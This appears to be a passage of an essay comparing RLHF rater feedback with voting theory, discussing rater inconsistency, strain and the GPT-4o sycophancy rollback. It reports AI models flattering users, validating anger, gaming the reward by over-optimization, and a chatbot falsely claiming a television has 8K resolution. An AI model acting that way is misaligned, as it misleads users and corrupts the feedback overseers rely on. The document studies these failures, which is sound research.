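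Another defence is that users have a claim to be considered, even if raters don't. If raters stand in for groups with different needs, giving the best informed more weight could override everyone else's needs, as it can in an election. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that developers should combine preferences openly instead of hiding the decision in a single reward. In her scheme, a separate small reward model represents each rater, and a "jury" of these models votes on the possible answers under a published rule. Ideally, the jury would represent the people the decision affects. In her trial with simulated raters from different centuries, the choice of jury and voting rule could substantially change the outcome. Her method makes the weights easier to inspect and debate, but someone still has to choose the jury.

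An election decides only among the options on the ballot. Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that a reward model has to score any answer to any prompt, including answers that no rater saw. It is as if voters' opinions of this year's candidates decided every later election. Scoring unseen answers makes RLHF useful, since nobody could rate everything, but it also lets errors spread. If raters favour confident answers to medical questions that they cannot check, the reward model may learn to favour confidence in legal advice as well.

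### What carries over from the jury theorems

Independent errors can cancel among raters as they do among voters. If the 80 per cent who cannot check the facts guessed at random, the correct answer would get 60 per cent of the choices. Its reward lead would be ln 1.5, or 0.41, and with a penalty weight of 0.05, training from even odds would favour it by more than 3,000 to 1. Training can therefore amplify the influence of an informed minority as readily as a shared mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, for any number of answers, the reward normally ranks them by their true average benefit if raters' errors and differences scatter in the same way around every answer. The original example doesn't meet this condition, because the errors favour the pleasing answer.

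If raters choose the wrong answer 52 per cent of the time, adding more raters would not help, just as adding more voters would not. It would only measure that share more precisely. Distinguishing 52 per cent from 48 with reasonable confidence takes about 2,500 independent choices, so a smaller group might prefer the correct answer by luck.

OpenAI's 200,000 or more comparisons came from about 40 people, roughly 5,000 each, so there were far fewer independent judges than comparisons. The contractors all followed the same instructions, and if those instructions or the screening test favoured a certain kind of answer, all the comparisons would reflect it. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show how often they were right. If they were equally competent and their errors were independent, they would agree at that rate whether each was right 84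 per cent of the time or wrong 84 per cent of the time.

The version of the theorem in which each voter has her own true interest applies less well to raters. Even if 40 contractors judge perfectly what suits them, the majority's choice may be wrong for the millions of people who use the chatbot. The theorem would apply only if the contractors were right about users more often than not and the mix of users they had in mind matched the real one.

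Jury theorems also assume that the options are fixed before anyone votes. In RLHF, the language model keeps producing new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. Suppose one in a hundred of the original model's answers flatters the user, the answers are otherwise equally good, and raters prefer the flattering ones 60 per cent of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.05, 97 per cent of the trained model's answers would be flattering. Politicians also learn to say what wins votes, but they can't try nearly as many messages.

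Lambert calls this danger over-optimization. The reward is at best a stand-in for what developers want, and a model can raise its score without giving better answers. Raters who judged the original answers well may misjudge the answers the model gives after training. Developers can collect new comparisons of the trained model's answers and refit the reward model. That should correct mistakes that only the reward model made, but if raters prefer flattery, the new comparisons will contain the same error as the old ones.

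## What happens when raters are mistaken

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings express no preference, not even one for flattery. They think researchers have worked hard on combining raters' judgments but have hardly asked whether the raters had formed any. They borrow Converse's idea of non-attitudes and look for them as he did, by checking whether people give the same answer when asked again.

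### Ratings that change

Ghafouri and colleagues drew partly on PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which the same rater had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and another 14 as preferences that raters had made up on the spot from whatever came to mind. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because neutrality can look either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like misunderstandings of the task, and one looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

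This classification depends on how the researchers read the content. They call an unstable rating a non-attitude when the content contains nothing to have a preference about, so all the unstable ratings of greetings predictably fell into that class. A random score for a greeting also does little harm.

Their other dataset, PluriHarms, is more worrying, because its raters scored how harmful users' requests were. On three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words, 17 per cent of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version.

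Ghafouri and colleagues then divided the PluriHarms raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average. In the paper's summary, they present this as the effect of removing the inconsistent raters, but if the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. They also simulated panels of five raters, which decided by majority whether each request was harmful, and report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. In the appendix, they count 17 changed verdicts when the panels came only from the consistent half, and 11 when they came only from the inconsistent half.

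They conclude that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency, so their errors do not cancel. But random answers could produce the same gap. Random answers split evenly in a vote between two options, but average 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the careful half of a group scores a request at 80 and the other half answers at random, the group's average falls to 65, even though nobody has a lenient opinion.

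Random answers also matter more in a panel of five than in an electorate. If careful raters call a request harmful 80 per cent of the time, a panel of five careful raters will reach that verdict 94 per cent of the time. If half the pool answers at random, a panel of five drawn from it will do so only 76 per cent of the time. A panel of a thousand would almost always call the request harmful in either case.

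### What consistency can show

The measure that separates the two halves also has a weakness. It compares how much a rater's scores vary among requests on one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary among requests picked at random from all those she rated. Because it doesn't use repeated questions, a rater who carefully distinguishes mild requests from serious ones on the same theme could look inconsistent, while one who reacts only to the theme would look very consistent.

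Repeating the same question is a better test, but an unstable answer can still contain information. Someone who prefers answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on that preference can be reasonable. They also accept that a rater may consistently answer the wrong question. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting. If both repeat their choices, a consistency check won't reveal that they are judging different things.

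Consistency also does not show that a rater's choice is good for the user. A rater who always prefers the flattering answer passes every retest. Retests are useful for finding raters who have no view, but they do not identify raters who are consistently mistaken.

### Conditions that affect many raters

Raters' working conditions may also affect their choices. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesises that the strain of rating distressing material for long periods under pressure makes raters favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If so, collecting more ratings would not remove the effect.

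Let *p* be the share of raters who would normally choose a given answer, *f* the fraction of ratings made under strain, and *δ* the amount by which strain raises the probability of choosing it. The observed share is then

(1 − *f*)*p* + *f*(*p* + *δ*) = *p* + *fδ*.

The number of raters does not appear in this formula. In one of the paper's examples, a fifth of ratings come from strained raters, and strain makes a rater 15 percentage points more likely to prefer one of two answers. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, and that answer's reward lead rises from zero to about 0.12. With a penalty weight of 0.05, as in the earlier examples, training would turn even odds into about 11 to 1 in its favor.

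This can happen even if the raters' errors are uncorrelated, as long as strained raters lean the same way. Correlation is a separate problem because it makes the shift harder to detect. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. With 48 raters, chance typically moves the result by about 7 percentage points, which would easily hide a shift of 3 points.

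All these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain has changed the choices of RLHF raters, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators. Their main test is whether raters' preferences drift with exposure to distressing material, and only the companies that hold the records can run it. Other irrelevant influences on ratings are easier to observe. In *Worth the Wait?* (2026), for example, users judged the same answers more harshly when the text appeared all at once than when it appeared gradually.

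### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users' stated views, is the best-documented case in which people's ratings may have made a chatbot worse. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Perez and colleagues found this tendency in language models, and Sharma and colleagues found that people's recorded preferences favoured answers that showed it.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

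Users' ratings contributed in two ways. First, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Second, before the release, it let a small number of users try the model, and they reacted favourably. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because users seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

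A small change in the weight of a reward can change which answer scores higher overall. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.1 lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 0.2 higher on thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the candid answer leads by 0.025. If they make up 40 per cent, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, even though nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

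OpenAI is candid about its decision to release the model but tentative about what caused the sycophancy. It had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so we can't tell from this case how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings. Still, the case shows that asking users again in a trial may not catch an error their ratings helped cause.

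### Whether people prefer answers that harm them

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether flattery does harm. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who is in the wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time on average.

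They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in quarrels of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other. Those who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and in the real conflicts they were 13 per cent more willing to use the endorsing chatbot again.

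Whether flattery left these people worse off depends on who was at fault. In the imagined quarrels, the researchers judged fault by the verdict of Reddit's readers, which is itself a majority judgment. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, and a person who has done nothing wrong may lose little by not apologising. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their relationships afterwards.

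Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. But Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies and found that people often took them as approval, so comparison with a neutral chatbot may not isolate the effect of flattery either.

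Ibrahim and colleagues did find a negative effect over a longer period. They had 1,364 people either discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks or use no chatbot. People given a sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their social lives than those given a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). The difference is small, and the sycophantic group spent no less time with other people.

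In a further experiment, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which to keep talking to. This is close to what a rater does. Most (54.6 per cent) chose the sycophantic chatbot, and they tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

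The economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report more encouraging results in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money between investments or estimating a probability. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for the participant's side than against it. Even so, the conversation moved people away from their first leaning on average, and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The useful information in the chatbot's replies apparently influenced them more than the flattery did.

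When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a majority chose the sycophantic chatbot. These findings could both hold if people like some flattery but not too much. Training on their choices would then produce a moderately flattering chatbot, and further training would not make it more sycophantic.

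People may also penalise only the flattery they notice. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants who found a chatbot more obsequious rated its information lower in quality, with correlations of about −0.3. Their ratings were almost unrelated to how uncritically they thought it agreed with them. If raters behave the same way, their choices could train a model to stop gushing but still agree uncritically.

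### Correcting raters' mistakes

Each main proposal for improving ratings resembles one for improving elections and gives someone the authority to decide which ratings are mistaken.

The simplest remedy is to rely on experts, as Mill wanted to do with his extra votes. In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers' unease was a better guide than users' ratings, and OpenAI has since promised to let such doubts block a release. But this is only one case, and OpenAI does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out well. Experts can also share a mistake. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the results of their study, 82 per cent wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already leaned.

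OpenAI's testers judged the model partly against the company's published rules for how its models should behave, which discourage sycophancy. A company that uses experts this way decides both what counts as a good answer and who is qualified to recognise one. That is easy to defend when the question is whether a drug is safe, but harder when a user wants sympathy and the expert thinks she needs criticism.

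A second proposal is to give more weight to reliable raters. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating some of the items raters judge and giving less weight to those who contradict themselves. They estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items in a $5,000 job would cost only $250. But they leave open whether weighting or filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

Nitzan and Paroush's formula for the best weights requires each voter's competence, and consistency is a poor substitute. Suppose 60 per cent of raters always choose a flattering answer, while the other 40 per cent choose a candid one three times out of four. The flattering answer gets

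0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70 per cent

of the choices. If the developer drops the raters who waver, it gets all of them.

Weighting raters by consistency can change whose values count, even though nobody has to say which answer is right. In PluriHarms, it would have made the overall judgment of harm stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and political traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so the weighting would probably not single out a recognisable social group. This partly answers Estlund's objection to giving educated voters more say. But the weighting would still reduce the influence of people who think a request is harmless, and some of them may be right.

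Helping raters check the answers is more like a Deliberative Poll, since everyone keeps an equal say. Raters who can run code or look up a source can correct themselves, so nobody has to overrule them. In the earlier example with a pleasing wrong answer, raising the share of raters who could check from 20 to 25 per cent made training favour the correct one. This works only where there is something to check, and raters can't look up whether a stranger should apologise to his brother.

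A simple warning is not enough. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the reply lower, but the reply influenced their judgment of the quarrel just as much. Someone also has to choose the sources used for checking, just as someone has to write a Deliberative Poll's briefing papers.

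### Asking after the consequences

Users can sometimes check an answer by acting on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked people to rate their own conversations with chatbots, then to rate them again later. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings. By the second rating, some people had run the code or tried the ideas they had been given. When people's trust in an answer changed, it usually fell. The evidence for this is weak (*p* = 0.045), and none of the other qualities they rated changed significantly.

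Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, based a training method on this kind of hindsight. They argue that a rater normally has to predict how an answer will turn out, and that the answer itself can influence the prediction. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a shopper that a television has the 8K resolution she wants. She will give the chatbot a good rating if she rates it before the television arrives. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so their method uses an AI model to simulate what the shopper would do and what would happen to her. The rater sees the simulated outcome before judging.

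To test their method, Liang and colleagues scored each simulated shopper's result. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid £1,000 when a suitable product was available for £800 scored 0.8. When they trained a model on immediate ratings, the shoppers' satisfaction rose but their score fell below zero. When they trained it on ratings given after the simulated outcome, both rose, and the score became positive. Another language model provided the ratings in these experiments, but they report that their method also improved results and satisfaction in a study with human participants.

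Even an imperfect simulation removes the reward for deception if it runs separately from what the chatbot told the shopper, because a more misleading answer cannot make the simulated television any better. But if the simulation always underestimates how often a brand breaks down, every rater who sees it will be wrong about that brand.

Bentham trusted people to judge what they had already experienced, and hindsight ratings apply the same idea. They may work better than voters' judgments of governments by results. A drought affects millions of voters at once, but one user's bad luck with a restaurant is mostly unrelated to another's, so much of the luck should average out over many ratings. A stock market crash would be an exception, because it would make much sensible advice look bad at the same time.

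This method is the least paternalistic of these remedies and the closest to Harsanyi's informed preference, because the user decides whether her first rating was wrong. OpenAI promised a similar change in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the withdrawn update, saying it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But hindsight works better for judging televisions than for judging personal advice. A man who lost a friend by following flattering advice may persuade himself that the friend was no loss, as Elster's fox did with the grapes he couldn't reach, and so rate the advice as favourably as he did at first.

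### Mistakes and differences in values

Many researchers think it is wrong to treat disagreement among raters as error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review several of them. Sap and colleagues found that raters' identities and beliefs affect which language they label as toxic. Plank argued that differences between people's labels are often informative. Davani and colleagues found that models which preserve each rater's perspective can outperform models trained on majority labels on subjective tasks. On this view, a developer who corrects the minority's labels discards the minority's perspective.

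A single round of ratings cannot show which view is right. Suppose 70 per cent of raters choose answer A. Every rater could have a 70 per cent chance of choosing A each time, or 70 per cent could always choose A and the rest always choose B. In both cases, two raters picked at random will disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The developer can distinguish the cases by asking the same raters again, because raters will contradict themselves 42 per cent of the time in the first case and never in the second.

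A retest can therefore show that some disagreement comes from raters answering inconsistently, but it cannot show that the rest reflects values, because people can also be consistently wrong about a fact. If 30 per cent of raters always choose the answer with the wrong dose of a medicine, the developer should not preserve their perspective. The developer can check the facts when they are available. Otherwise, it helps to ask raters what they believe about the answer they prefer.

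People can prefer a flattering answer without being mistaken about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined users' discussions of ChatGPT. In about 9 per cent of them, people raised serious concerns about sycophancy, for example that it could reinforce bad decisions. Others valued the validation, and some compared it to a technique that therapists use. A lonely person, for instance, may know that a chatbot will take her side and want comfort rather than advice. She may still be worse off by an objective standard that counts honest criticism as good for people, but this is a disagreement about values.

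Cheng and colleagues' participants often seem to have mistaken flattery for objectivity. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own views. A preference based on that mistake doesn't show that they would choose flattery if they recognised it. But a user who makes this mistake and one who knowingly prefers flattery may click the same button, and the reward model then receives the same data from each.

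When people really do differ in values, developers could let each user choose a style. OpenAI has said it will give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. Nobody would then have to accept a majority's taste for flattery, but people who mistake flattery for objectivity could choose more of it. Their choice would also affect people who didn't make it, such as a friend still waiting for the user's apology.
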